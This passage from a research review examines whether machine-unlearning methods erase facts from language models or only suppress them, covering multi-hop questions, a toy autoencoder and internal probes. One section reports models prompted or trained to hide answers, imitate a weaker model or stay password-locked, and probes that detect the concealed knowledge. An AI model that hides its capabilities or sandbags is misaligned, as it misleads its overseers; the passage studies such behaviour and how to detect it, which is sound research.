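For direct questions about NATO, this gives 0.743 × (1 − 0.136)² = 0.555. The best stopping point for each model was chosen using 15 of the 150 answers in the final set, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they are. An automatic classifier labelled the answers. Judged against a human annotator's labels on earlier answers, it missed about a quarter of the answers dominated by the narrative, and about a quarter of those it flagged were not dominated by it.

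A model can also get a high SCE score despite serious damage. On the Taiwan narrative in English, TAIDE-Gemma scored a perfect 1.000, but the average per-token probability it gave to answers it was supposed to keep fell by a factor of about 118. Gemma-12B scored 0.982 on the same narrative, and its corresponding probability fell by a factor of only 1.1. The Gemma-12B result shows that a model can stop endorsing a narrative without much other harm, at least on these measures.

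The new answers still seem to draw on knowledge of the narrative, though. When asked to compare the two explanations for the war, the altered Gemma answered that Russia chose to invade and had claimed NATO expansion as its reason, although Ukraine wasn't joining NATO. The model must still contain the argument to contradict it. LENS counts this answer as a success because it tests whether a model gives the narrative credibility, so a model that retains the narrative could pass by explaining and rejecting it. Makovska and Fletcher describe the result as a shift in the models' explanations rather than erasure.

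Other prompts contained no real names and described only a structure, in which an alliance A expands near B, and B attacks C. Out of 27,720 answers, the number that named NATO, Russia and Ukraine and repeated the narrative rose from 0 to 43 after unlearning. For Taiwan, the number rose from 40 to 68. These are tiny fractions (0.16% and 0.25%), but in both cases unlearning made the models slightly more likely to supply the names when given only the structure.

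### Four ways to ask about a deleted fact

Relational expression is easier to test than plot or argument, because a question about a fact usually has a definite answer. Suppose a developer trains a model to stop answering "Who is Stephen King's spouse?", to which the answer is Tabitha King. There are several other ways to ask for the same information:

| Type of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Rephrased | Whom did Stephen King marry? |
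| Subject-replaced | Who is Stephen Edwin King's spouse? |
| Reversed | Who is Tabitha King's husband? |
| One-step inferred | Who is the author of *The Shining* married to? |

The rephrased question changes only the wording, and the subject-replaced question refers to King by another name. The reversed question starts from the answer to the original question. To answer the inferred question, the model must first work out that King wrote *The Shining*.

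An unmodified model may answer questions about a fact correctly in only one direction, so failing the reversed question after unlearning is weak evidence that the fact was removed, unless the model could answer that question before.

*Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) used these four types to test 15 unlearning methods on three data sets. The altered models could still recall paraphrased answers, and their intermediate layers still contained the target facts. A method that passes on its training questions may therefore have changed only how the model responds to a particular wording.

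Wang and colleagues propose PERMU, a method that lowers the probabilities of all the tokens associated with an answer together. They report improvements of up to 50.40% on the target data and 40.73% on the related questions. These results are promising for suppression, but lowering the probabilities of more tokens is not in itself evidence that the fact is gone from the model.

### Three routes to Stephen King

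Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, generate their questions from a model's answers before unlearning. They ask the model about a person, split its answers into links such as "*The Shining* – written by – Stephen King", and then ask about each new thing in those answers. This builds a network of facts that they can use to test several unlearning methods.

The most direct question with King as its answer is "Who wrote *The Shining*?" A two-step question asks who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance, so the model has to connect Torrance to *The Shining* and *The Shining* to King. A third kind of question uses an alias, such as "Stephen Edwin King" in place of his usual name. In two-step questions, the researchers also substituted aliases for the intermediate item.

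Shah and colleagues tested twelve methods on Llama-3.1-8B using the famous people from RWKU. The table shows how often the model still gave the supposedly forgotten answer, and its accuracy on neighbouring facts it should have kept, such as the name of the protagonist in *The Shining*.

| Method | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.6% | 97.2% | 84.1% | 98.9% |
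| Prompt only | 14.7% | 19.2% | 28.5% | 34.2% |
| ULD | 11.2% | 18.7% | 28.1% | 74.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 19.3% | 23.8% | 31.2% | 44.6% |
| NPO | 16.2% | 22.9% | 30.7% | 47.1% |
| Average of all twelve | 20.1% | 27.0% | 33.9% | 61.7% |

On average, the altered models kept about 20% of the original model's accuracy on one-step questions and 40% on three-step questions, even though the original model did worse on the longer ones. Aliases made much less difference than question length, raising accuracy on two-step questions from 27.0% to 29.4%. Asking the model to reason step by step made no real difference.

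The second step of the Jack Torrance question, from *The Shining* to King, is the deleted fact. If the model had really lost that fact, knowing the protagonist's name would get it only as far as the book. Inference from the facts it was allowed to keep therefore doesn't quite explain its answer.

Either the link was never removed, therefore, or the correct answer must have come from another source. The model may separately associate Torrance with King, perhaps from reviews that mention both. It may also have guessed, since King is an obvious choice for a horror novel. These possibilities would be easier to rule out with an obscure author such as Morvane.

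Shah and colleagues suggest that unlearning damages the path through the network that direct questions normally take. They used PatchScopes to turn activations from different layers into readable text. For the direct question, King mostly appeared in the intermediate layers. For the Torrance question, the book appeared in layers 1 to 11 and its author in layers 12 to 32. If unlearning mainly disrupts the usual path, a question that takes a different path might still elicit the answer.

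The prompt-only result counts against this explanation. That method changes no weights, so it can't have damaged any path, yet its accuracy also rises from 14.7% to 28.5% as the questions get longer. ULD shows the same pattern, and it also leaves the original model's weights unchanged, subtracting a helper model's scores from the original's. Shah and colleagues also analysed the layers of the original model and did not trace what unlearning did to them.

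A simpler possibility is that all these methods respond to signs that a question is about King, and a longer question contains fewer of those signs. Ren and colleagues suspected a similar trigger in their survey. Such a trigger might also explain why the model trained to forget Harry Potter produced "Quaffle" from a description of the game.

### When other facts give the answer away

Sometimes people can work out a deleted fact from the ones that remain. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) give the example of deleting from a model the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano. If the model still contains the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, anyone can infer that it is a volcano.

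To measure this, Wei and colleagues chose 200 facts that each model knew from YAGO3-10, a database built partly from Wikipedia. They then searched for chains of up to three facts connecting the two ends of a target fact. For each link, the model had to say whether it was true by choosing "Yes", "No" or "Unknown". They measured the model's uncertainty by the entropy of its three probabilities:

H = −Σ P log₂ P

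A link counts as known if the model chooses "Yes" and the entropy is at most 1, the value for an even split between two options. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 90% and each of the others 5%, the entropy is 0.57, so the link counts as known.

A second model, OpenAI's o4-mini, reads the surviving facts with their uncertainties and rates from 0 to 5 how confidently it can infer the target. The unlearning score is the average relative drop in this rating, so a fall from 5 to 2 scores 0.6. For comparison, the researchers also calculated a score from the target fact alone. These are the results for NPO, trained either on plain sentences or on questions in the same "Yes", "No" or "Unknown" format as the test:

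| Model | Training text | Score from the target fact alone | Score with supporting facts | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Sentences | 0.181 | 0.010 | 99% |
| Llama 3 8B | Questions | 0.690 | 0.585 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Sentences | 0.389 | 0.244 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Questions | 0.055 | 0.004 | 93% |

Across all the methods, the score usually fell by at least 20% when the judge could use supporting facts. In some cases, the form of the training text mattered even more. On Llama, NPO looked nearly four times as effective after training on questions as after training on sentences, but on Qwen it looked more effective after training on sentences. Of the 20 combinations of model and method, 14 scored higher on the target fact after training on questions. The match between the training and test formats probably helped, so part of what looks like forgetting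 may be a change in how the model answers that kind of question.

More aggressive training can close the gap between the two scores, but often by damaging the model's knowledge of related facts. Gradient ascent on all of Llama's weights, with questions as the training text, brought the score with supporting facts to 0.622, but only 26% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts stayed the same.

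Wei and colleagues describe a case where the target fact was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building complex in Toronto. Unlearning raised the model's entropy for this fact from 0.252 to 1.127, so the fact no longer counted as known. The model was still fairly sure that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties, and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The judge could infer from those two facts that B+H had created the complex.

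That is a reasonable guess but not a valid deduction, because an architect can be known for working with a property company without having designed every building it owns. The judge also made the connection itself, and the altered model might not have been able to. The test therefore measures what a capable judge could infer from the model's answers, and does not show that a stored link between B+H and the building survived.

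Wei and colleagues checked this judge more carefully than most. They inspected 50 sets of facts by hand and found no case where the judge had used outside knowledge, and its ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students. Their finding that ordinary tests overestimate unlearning is convincing if the aim is to stop people from working out the fact, but it is weaker evidence that the unlearning methods failed to remove the fact itself.

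### Remembering an answer or working it out

A retrained reference model can help separate memory from inference. Suppose a developer deletes from a model the fact that Edda Morvane wrote *The Tin Orchard*. The model should still keep the information from other pages that the novel's author grew up in a lighthouse and that Morvane did too. When asked who wrote the book, the altered model outputs "Morvane" 40% of the time.

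The developer trains a new model without the authorship fact but with the lighthouse pages, and asks it the same question. If it also answers "Morvane" about 40% of the time, the lighthouse pages are enough to explain the altered model's answers. If it does so only 5% of the time, the other 35 points most likely come from a surviving trace of the deleted fact. If it does so 70% of the time, the altered model gives the name less often than a model that can only infer it, which would be a sign of suppression.

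Neither Wei and colleagues nor Shah and colleagues compare their altered models with a retrained one, so it is hard to tell how much of the 34% accuracy on three-step questions comes from memory and how much from inference or guesswork.

As the English-and-Korean experiment showed, even a close match with a retrained model would not prove erasure, because one model may have stored the answers while the other infers them. A tester could check for this difference by removing the lighthouse pages from the training of both models. If only the retrained model then stopped producing "Morvane", the altered model probably did not need those pages to produce the name.

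Whether a model recalls a person's private address or infers it may not matter much to that person, because the address is exposed either way. The difference does matter for choosing a remedy, because deleting the stored address more thoroughly won't help if the model can infer it from other facts.

### Deleting facts that should stay

One response is to delete the supporting facts as well. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *UIPE*, arguing that existing methods overlook how logically related knowledge affects unlearning. But the supporting facts are often true, harmless and useful in their own right, and few people would want a model to forget, for example, that Mount Fuji has a crater.

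The two graph studies can score the same loss in opposite ways. Shah and colleagues count it as damage if a model that has forgotten King also forgets that Jack Torrance is the protagonist of *The Shining*. Wei and colleagues hold that unlearning should also disrupt facts that help someone infer the target, so they leave such facts out when they measure damage to the surrounding knowledge.

Shah and colleagues found that average accuracy fell from 98.9% to 61.7% on facts one step from the target, and from 98.1% to 67.7% on facts two steps away. With the prompt, accuracy on the nearest facts was lower still, at 34.2%. The prompt didn't change the model's weights, so the model must still have known most of the answers it no longer gave. An apparent loss of neighbouring knowledge can therefore be suppression too. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs raised NPO's accuracy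 on the nearest facts from 47.1% to 69.6%, while its accuracy on one-step questions about the target rose only from 16.2% to 17.8%.

In *FaithUn*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) use the term "superficial unlearning" both when a method leaves behind connected knowledge it should have removed and when it erases knowledge it should have kept.

It is easier to decide which connected facts should be removed when the target is a document. If Morvane's memoir and a newspaper both report that she won a prize, removing the memoir from a model should leave the prize in place but remove any story that appears only in the memoir. *DUSK* (2026) introduces a benchmark to test this, using documents that contain both shared and unique facts. None of the nine methods it tests separates the two reliably. They often remove the surface text, but they either lose shared information or leave some of the unique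 information behind.

Fame probably makes unlearning harder, because more documents repeat the same facts about a famous person. In *The Silence of the Facts*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) tested four unlearning methods on two models and found that popular entities are harder to remove from larger models, which often lose related knowledge in the process. Rare facts were much easier to remove without side effects. Tests on invented authors like those in TOFU, whose facts appear nowhere else, may therefore make unlearning look cleaner than it would be for Stephen King.

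## A small network that hides a feature

Researchers can follow a single feature from input to output in a small enough network, but they can't trace the name Edda Morvane number by number through a language model. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) built a small network, trained it to stop reporting one feature, and then tried to bring the feature back.

### Sixteen features in four dimensions

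The network is an *autoencoder*, which is trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. Each input is a list of 16 numbers, one for each feature. Each feature has a 10% chance of being present, independently of the others. A present feature has a magnitude between 0.2 and 1, and an absent one is 0.

The encoder, a matrix E, turns the 16 numbers into four, called the hidden state h. The decoder, a matrix U with a list of biases b, turns those four back into 16 outputs:

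h = Ex

x̂ = ReLU(Uh + b)

Each output's score is its row of U multiplied by h, plus its bias. Because of the ReLU, the network reports a feature only if that feature's score is positive.

Sixteen features can't each have their own dimension, so they have to overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks learn this kind of overlap, called *superposition*, when features are rarely present. In the simplest case, two features, A and B, point in opposite directions along one axis, so the hidden state's position on that axis depends on x_B − x_A. One output reads the positive side and another reads the negative side.

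*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calculates the expected error when two features share one axis and when they don't, assuming each feature is either 0 or 1 and is present with probability p. If the network uses the axis for only one feature, it misses the other whenever it appears, so the expected error is p. If the two features share the axis, the network makes errors only when both appear, but then it gets both wrong, so the expected error is 2p². At p = 10%, the expected error is 0.10 without sharing and 0.02 with sharing.

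Samanta and colleagues imposed this arrangement on A and B in 100 of their networks, but it sometimes arises in training without being imposed. In a separate set of training runs, A and B ended up nearly opposite 5% of the time when they were independent, and 48% of the time when the data never contained both at once.

### Silencing one output

If A and B lie on the same axis, no linear edit to the hidden state can remove B's contribution and keep A's. When the researchers removed the axis in 30 networks, the error on A more than doubled, from 0.020 to 0.046. A linear edit can separate two directions that are not exactly opposite, but it must stretch some hidden states by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the directions. At ρ = −0.9, the minimum factor is about 2.3.

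The alternative is to leave the hidden state alone and silence B's output. The researchers froze the encoder and trained the decoder to minimise

L = average over the 16 outputs of (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)² + x̂_B²

The first part of the loss is still lower when the B output is accurate, but it divides B's error by 16, so the penalty counts 16 times as much. The total loss is lowest when the output is one seventeenth of B's true magnitude, or 0.047 when B is 0.8. Training usually overshot this value, and B's score fell so low that ReLU turned nearly all its outputs into zeros. Training can then get stuck, because an output that is zero on every input provides no signal for changing the weights. The other 15 outputs matched those of networks trained without the penalty exactly, because the encoder was frozen and each output has its own row and bias.

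### The arithmetic of one input

After suppression, the bias on B's output was about −0.77 on average. The score still rose with B in all 100 networks. To see how both can be true, suppose that the score rises by 0.5 for each unit of B, and that the bias was −0.1 before suppression (both numbers are invented). Because A points the other way, it lowers the score by the same amount:

score = 0.5 · (x_B − x_A) − 0.77

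With B at 0.8 and nothing else present, the score is 0.40 − 0.77 = −0.37, and ReLU turns it into 0. Even with B at its maximum of 1, the score would be −0.27, which ReLU would also turn into 0.

| Input | Score | Output | Output with the old bias | Absolute value of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B at 0.8 | −0.37 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| B at 0.4 | −0.57 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| Nothing | −0.77 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 |
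| A at 0.8 | −1.17 | 0 | 0 | 1.17 |
| A and B at 0.8 | −0.77 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 |

The inputs with B alone still have the highest scores in the second column, in the right order. The outputs in the third column are all the same.

### Restoring one bias

Samanta and colleagues put back the old bias and changed nothing else. They measured detection by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that B's output is higher for a random input that contains B than for a random input that doesn't, with a tie counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and one that always gets the order backwards scores 0.

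In the suppressed networks, nearly every comparison was a tie at zero, and the AUROC was 0.505. Restoring the one bias raised it to 0.815. At a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the networks now detected 36% of the inputs that contained B.

For a second set of 30 networks, the researchers also report the AUROC before suppression, which was 0.853. Suppression lowered it to 0.504. Restoring the old bias, a single number, raised it to 0.820 and recovered about 90% of the lost detection. Restoring B's row of weights without the bias raised it only to 0.557.

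This experiment could not have erased B, because the frozen encoder kept B's contribution to the hidden state exactly as it was. The experiment is useful because it shows where the suppression was, which was mostly in one bias. The repair needs a saved copy of that bias, so Samanta and colleagues don't present it as a practical attack.

Some of the remaining missed detections also occur in the original network, so suppression doesn't cause them. In the last row of the table, A and B cancel out, which produces the same hidden state as an empty input. Likewise, A alone at 0.3 produces the same hidden state as A at 0.6 with B at 0.3, so no decoder could be right about B in both cases.

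### A recovery that isn't one

If a score is stuck below zero, an obvious fix is to take its absolute value. On inputs that contain B, this seems to work about as well as restoring the bias. It reduces the mean squared error on B from 0.397 to 0.229, while restoring the bias reduces it to 0.223.

The last column of the table shows that the absolute value is lowest when B is strong and highest when A is present without B. Its AUROC was 0.159 on mixed inputs, far worse than guessing, and 0 in all 100 networks when the researchers compared B alone with A alone. On inputs without B, the mean squared error was 0.912, compared with 0.001 with the restored bias. A tester who tried only inputs with B would have counted this as a recovery.

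The same mistake is easy to make with a language model. If an attacker raises the score of "Morvane" far enough, the model will say she wrote *The Tin Orchard*, but also that she wrote every other novel. Samanta and colleagues tried a small version of this on a toy transformer, the type of network behind language models. Raising the bias on a suppressed token increased its average probability from 0.0031 to 0.0035. Adding to a token's score always raises its probability, so they rightly don't count this as recovery.

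*Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard a recovery test can be to interpret without such controls. The researchers tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers. For a forgotten class such as birds, they found the internal features specific to it, compared their values in the original and altered networks, and added ten times the difference to the altered network. Most methods were reversible. But the same procedure also worked on a general pretrained network that had been retrained on every class except birds, raising its accuracy on bird images from 0% to more than 95%.

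Jang and colleagues conclude that the bird features came from pretraining and that retraining did not remove them. That is plausible, but the patch also carries over information from the original network, which may have supplied part of the answer. The patch doesn't work on every network, since accuracy stayed at 0% when the forgetting method reset whole layers. The reported accuracies cover only images of the forgotten class, so the patched networks may also misclassify some trucks as birds.

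### When the encoder can change

The result changes when suppression can also alter the encoder. Samanta and colleagues repeated the experiment with the encoder learning at different speeds. They measured how much B contributed to the hidden state and trained a linear probe to detect B from a weighted sum of the four hidden numbers.

| Encoder's learning rate | Size of B's contribution | AUROC of linear probe |
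|---|---|---|
| Zero (frozen) | 0.200 | 0.867 |
| 1% of the decoder's | 0.162 | 0.806 |
| 10% of the decoder's | 0.013 | 0.528 |
| Same as the decoder's | 0.002 | 0.511 |

At equal rates, B's contribution shrank by about 99%. Restoring the old bias now gave an AUROC of 0.501, no better than guessing, because hardly any signal was left to expose.

By these two tests, the network seems to have lost B. A more flexible probe, made of many small decision trees, still reached 0.722, compared with 0.931 before suppression. One likely reason is that about a fifth of the inputs contain none of the other 15 features. On those inputs, the hidden state is exactly zero without B and very slightly different from zero with it, and a decision tree can detect that difference however small it is. A probe that got those inputs right and guessed on the rest would score about 0.69.

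A trace this faint is easily lost in noise. When the researchers added random noise at a tenth of the hidden state's original typical size, the tree probe fell to 0.502, compared with 0.915 under the same noise before suppression. Whether the network has "erased" B therefore depends on whether the test allows very small numbers to be read without noise.

### How the other outputs weaken B

The penalty on B's output looks like the natural culprit, but it did little of the damage. Samanta and colleagues took the 30 networks that they had suppressed with a frozen encoder, unfroze it, and continued training in three ways:

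| Further training | Size of B's contribution | Linear probe | Tree probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 0.867 | 0.931 |
| Other 15 outputs only, B present as usual | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 |
| Other 15 outputs only, B always absent | 0.200 | 0.702 | 0.927 |
| B's output only | 0.176 | 0.882 | 0.944 |

Training the other outputs almost wiped out B's contribution, even though B's own output played no part in that training. The reason is interference. All the features share four dimensions, so whenever B is present it shifts the hidden state and disturbs the other outputs. B is independent of the other features, so the disturbance never helps to predict them. For a simplified network, the researchers prove that

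error on the other outputs = error without B's influence + (σ²/n) · vᵀHv

Here v is B's contribution to the hidden state, σ² is the variance of B's magnitude, n is 16, and H describes how strongly the other outputs respond to each hidden direction. The last term is never negative, so training shrinks any part of v that affects the other outputs. The proof assumes the rest of the network stays fixed, which isn't true in real training, but the experiment shows the same effect.

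In an ordinary autoencoder, training preserves that contribution because B's output depends on it. Once that output is suppressed, little in the training preserves the contribution.

In the control run, B was always absent and so couldn't disturb anything, and its contribution stayed at exactly 0.200. The linear probe's score still dropped to 0.702, because the other features had moved and now interfered with the probe. A falling probe score therefore doesn't prove that the signal has shrunk.

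### What might carry over to language models

Samanta and colleagues say they have not shown that unlearning in language models works this way, but language models can also hide information without removing it. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget? Hidden-State Leakage in Model Unlearning*, prove that information can remain in a direction that has no effect on the output of a language model's last layer. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that most of the unlearning methods they tested on open-weight models appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

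The single-bias repair is much less likely to carry over to language models. Adding one trainable layer to the toy network broke the repair, which then raised the AUROC only from 0.509 to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. Language models have dozens of layers, and many recent ones use gated neurons instead of plain ReLU. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out in *GLUScope* that such a neuron has two inputs that can each be positive or negative, and that it sometimes behaves quite differently across the four sign combinations.

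A language model's output also has no cut-off at zero. Softmax gives every token some probability, so a suppressed name becomes unlikely but keeps its place in the ranking. The closest version of the toy network replaces ReLU with a smooth function called GELU. Suppression cut the typical size of its B output by 95%, but the AUROC fell only from 0.853 to 0.851. B could still be detected from the small outputs, so nothing needed restoring. Similarly, in the model trained to forget Harry Potter, the right answers became less likely but stayed more likely than the wrong ones.

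It is also unclear how often unrelated concepts share an axis in a large model. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition does not explain why neurons seem to mix concepts, and estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in one model have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with one job on its positive side and another on its negative side would count as two clean poles, even though this is how A and B are arranged. Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% of cases or fewer. The dispute matters less than it seems for hiding a feature, because restoring the bias still gave an AUROC of 0.811 when A and B were at right angles in the toy network.

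If the toy result held for language models, further training on other subjects could weaken a suppressed fact, but only if the fact kept interfering with that training. A retain set usually leaves out the target, so training on it is more like the run in which B was always absent and its contribution did not change. Facts about a novelist are also related to other text. Knowing who wrote *The Tin Orchard* helps a model predict reviews and interviews, so training on those pages might instead strengthen the link between the book and its author. A researcher could test this by suppressing Morvane's name, then training one copy of the model on text that mentions her and another on text that doesn't, without ever having either copy predict her name.

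## Whether the model still recognises the right answer

In the toy network, a linear probe found almost no trace of the suppressed feature, while a more flexible probe still found some. Two studies from September 2026 disagreed in a similar way about full-sized language models. Both looked inside models after unlearning with RMU and NPO, but one concluded that these methods remove knowledge and the other that they only hide it.

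### A guilty-knowledge test

Forensic examiners use the Concealed Information Test on suspects who deny knowing about a crime. They present the true detail, such as the weapon, among plausible decoys and look for a stronger response to it. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto adapted this test into the Probe of Internal Recognition (PIR), which reads a model's activations at the last token of each option in a multiple-choice question.

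To find out what recognition looks like, Dingeto uses questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each question, the method subtracts the average activations of the wrong options from the activations of the right one. It then averages those differences:

w = average over known questions of (x_right − average of x_wrong)

Each *x* is a list of activations, and *w* is the *recognition direction*. Each option in a new question gets the score x · w, and the highest-scoring option counts as the one the model recognises.

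Suppose the activations were only two numbers long and *w* was (2, −1). In a question about who wrote *The Tin Orchard*, the activations at "Morvane" are (1.5, 0.5), which gives a score of 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.5. The activations at three other novelists' names are (0.5, 1.0), (1.0, 1.5) and (0.2, 0.1), which give scores of 0, 0.5 and 0.3. Morvane has the highest score, so the probe picks that name regardless of what the model replies.

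Ten known questions were enough to find a direction that worked 82% of the time on Gemma-2-9B. A direction fitted on one subject also worked nearly as well on others, so it seems to capture whether an option is right rather than any particular fact. This strengthens the result, because a probe fitted on ten questions about another subject can't have learned the forgotten answers.

The reference level for the probe is its accuracy on questions the models didn't know, which Dingeto calls the *unknown-item baseline*. This was 28% to 40%, above the 25% expected from guessing.

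To check that the model uses this direction, Dingeto added *w* to the activations at a wrong option on questions Gemma knew. Gemma then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% when Dingeto added random directions and never when Dingeto added the output direction for the option's letter. The direction therefore influences the answer, but Dingeto doesn't claim that Gemma needs it to answer correctly.

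### Hidden answers and unlearned answers

The table shows how often the probe found the right answer when a model was hiding it, and how that rate changed after unlearning.

| Model and treatment | Recognition | Unknown-item baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models, prompted to answer wrongly | 0.70–0.87 | 0.28–0.40 |
| Gemma, trained to answer wrongly without a trigger | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Gemma, trained to imitate a weaker model | 0.63 | 0.34 |
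| Gemma, locked behind a password | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Gemma, disrupted by "circuit breaking" | 0.90 | about 0.30 |
| Gemma, RMU | 0.85 → 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RMU | 0.85 → 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NPO | 0.85 → 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 0.91 → 0.46 | not given |
| Zephyr-7B, NPO | 0.91 → 0.51 | not given |

Dingeto's summary gives a range of 0.85 to 0.93 for hidden answers, which leaves out the 0.63 for the model that imitated a weaker one. Even that figure is far above the baseline, while Gemma and Qwen fell almost exactly to the baseline after unlearning. Dingeto concludes that the probe distinguishes a model that will not answer from one that cannot.

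The unlearning also weakened recognition in subjects the model was supposed to keep. When Dingeto used RMU to remove only cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma, recognition fell to 0.34 in that subject, but it fell from 0.91 to 0.68 in biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 in chemistry as well.

The conclusion also depends on what "erasure" means. Dingeto counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it out, and accepts that light fine-tuning may bring some of it back. This definition is close to the prompt standard, and a model that meets it could still fail the relearning standard.

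### What an output layer can ignore

Reisizadeh and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, starting from a proof about the last layer. Softmax depends only on the differences between token scores, so adding 4 to all three scores in the first Edda Morvane example would leave the probability of her name at 94%.

Some direction in the final activations might likewise raise every token's score by the same amount. A model could then hold the answer along that direction without any effect on its output. The proof also covers directions that change the scores slightly unequally:

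I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² · Var(μ_S)

The left side is the mutual information between the answer S and the output token Z in a given context C, or how much the token reveals about the answer. μ_S is the average position along the direction when the answer is S, and Var is the variance of that average across answers. ε is the largest change in any token's score per unit of movement along the direction, excluding the shift shared by all tokens. If ε is zero, the output reveals nothing about the answer, however far apart the average positions are. A companion bound shows that the activations can still reveal a great deal about it.

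The theorem proves that a model could hide an answer this way, but not that RMU or NPO makes a model do so. It also assumes that the rest of the final activations carry no information about the answer. It doesn't quite match the experiments that follow, where some of the leaks come from earlier layers. If an answer is readable at layer 28 but not at the last layer, the layers in between have removed it, which is different from the output layer not using it.

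### Writing out answers from every layer

Reisizadeh and colleagues looked for hidden answers by training a separate decoder for each layer to write out the forgotten answers from that layer's activations. Each decoder started as a copy of the model's output layer. They trained the decoders on 80% of the forget set and tested them on the other 20%.

On TOFU, almost all the tested methods leaked more information from the model's hidden layers than from its replies. On MUSE-News, which uses real news articles, the models had almost stopped reproducing the articles word for word, but the decoders still recovered a significant amount of the text. On the biology part of WMDP, Zephyr's replies scored close to zero after NPO and two related methods, but the decoders still recovered substantial hazardous content.

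Whether RMU looked better than NPO depended on the form of the test. RMU had the lower accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions, 31.2% against 42.5%, but it leaked considerably more than NPO when the decoders wrote free text.

One MUSE question is about the year in which the television presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, which was 2005. After NPO the model's answer was "2004", but the decoder at layer 28 produced "2005", as it did for two other methods. This is limited evidence that the model retained the article, because the couple's civil partnership in December 2005 was widely reported, and a model never trained on the article might well have produced the right year.

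### How the same methods got two verdicts

The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions do. Both tested RMU and NPO on Zephyr-7B, though perhaps not on the same altered copies. Recognition on that model was still 0.46 and 0.51, above the other models' baselines, so Dingeto's probe also suggests that some knowledge survived.

The researchers also use different baselines. Dingeto asks whether recognition is higher than on questions the model doesn't know, while Reisizadeh and colleagues ask whether the decoder recovers more than the model outputs. A model that had never seen the facts could also fail their test if a decoder trained on most of the forget set guessed better than the model did.

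PIR depends on the model reacting to the right option when shown it. RMU scrambles the activations for forget-set text, including the signal that PIR measures, so recognition would fall whether or not the facts were still in the weights. But a decoder trained on the scrambled activations may learn to undo some of the scrambling.

The difference is not simply between linear probes and more powerful ones. *Representational Inertia* applied two linear probes to the same unlearned models. One predicted the letter of the right answer, and the other judged each option separately. Guessing would score about 0.25.

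| Probe in *Representational Inertia* (2026) | Original | RMU | SimNPO (a variant of NPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the answer's letter | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Judges each option | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.59 |

RMU removed about 80% of the signal above chance when measured with the letter probe, but only about 40% when measured with the option probe. A score from a single probe therefore depends partly on which probe was chosen.

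### Reading an answer or learning it

A trained decoder may find an answer because the model stored it or because the decoder learned it during training. For TOFU, each decoder trained on about 320 of the 400 forgotten questions with their answers. If the decoder is as large as Llama-3.2-1B's output layer, it has about 260 million weights, more than enough to memorise those answers.

Testing on the remaining 80 questions helps, but TOFU has 20 questions for each author, and the researchers don't mention keeping each author's questions in the same split. If they didn't, the decoder would have trained on about 16 answers for each author and been tested on the other four. Those 16 answers could easily reveal the author's nationality or genre.

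Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some evaluations re-teach the model during testing. They recommend giving the model as little new information as possible, and the same advice applies to a probe.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure the problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They train the same kind of probe on a *control task* with randomly assigned labels. Only the probe itself can learn those labels, since the model's activations can't contain them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, gives the resulting measure as

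selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe gets 60% of the real answers right and 55% of the random ones, most of its success may come from its own learning. Hewitt and Liang found that a probe could identify parts of speech about as accurately from a random representation as from one layer of the language model ELMo, but the ELMo probe had much higher selectivity, meaning a larger gap between its accuracy on real and random answers.

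Several other checks rule out other explanations. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of what models learn during pretraining, compares its probes with probes on an untrained model, on the words of the prompt and on random numbers. The two September studies ran only some of the checks that matter here:

| Check | What it could expose | Dingeto | Reisizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test questions | Memorised answers | Yes | Yes |
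| Shuffled labels | A probe that can fit anything | Yes | None reported |
| Guessing from the text alone | Options that look right | Yes | None reported |
| A model that never saw the facts | Answers that need no stored knowledge | No | No |

The text check matters when PIR has no list of options. For free-form trivia questions, Dingeto built a list from the model's own sampled answers. On a model trained to hide its knowledge, the probe picked the right answer 74% of the time, but a method using only the text did so 68% of the time. Dingeto therefore doesn't use this result to support the free-form claim.

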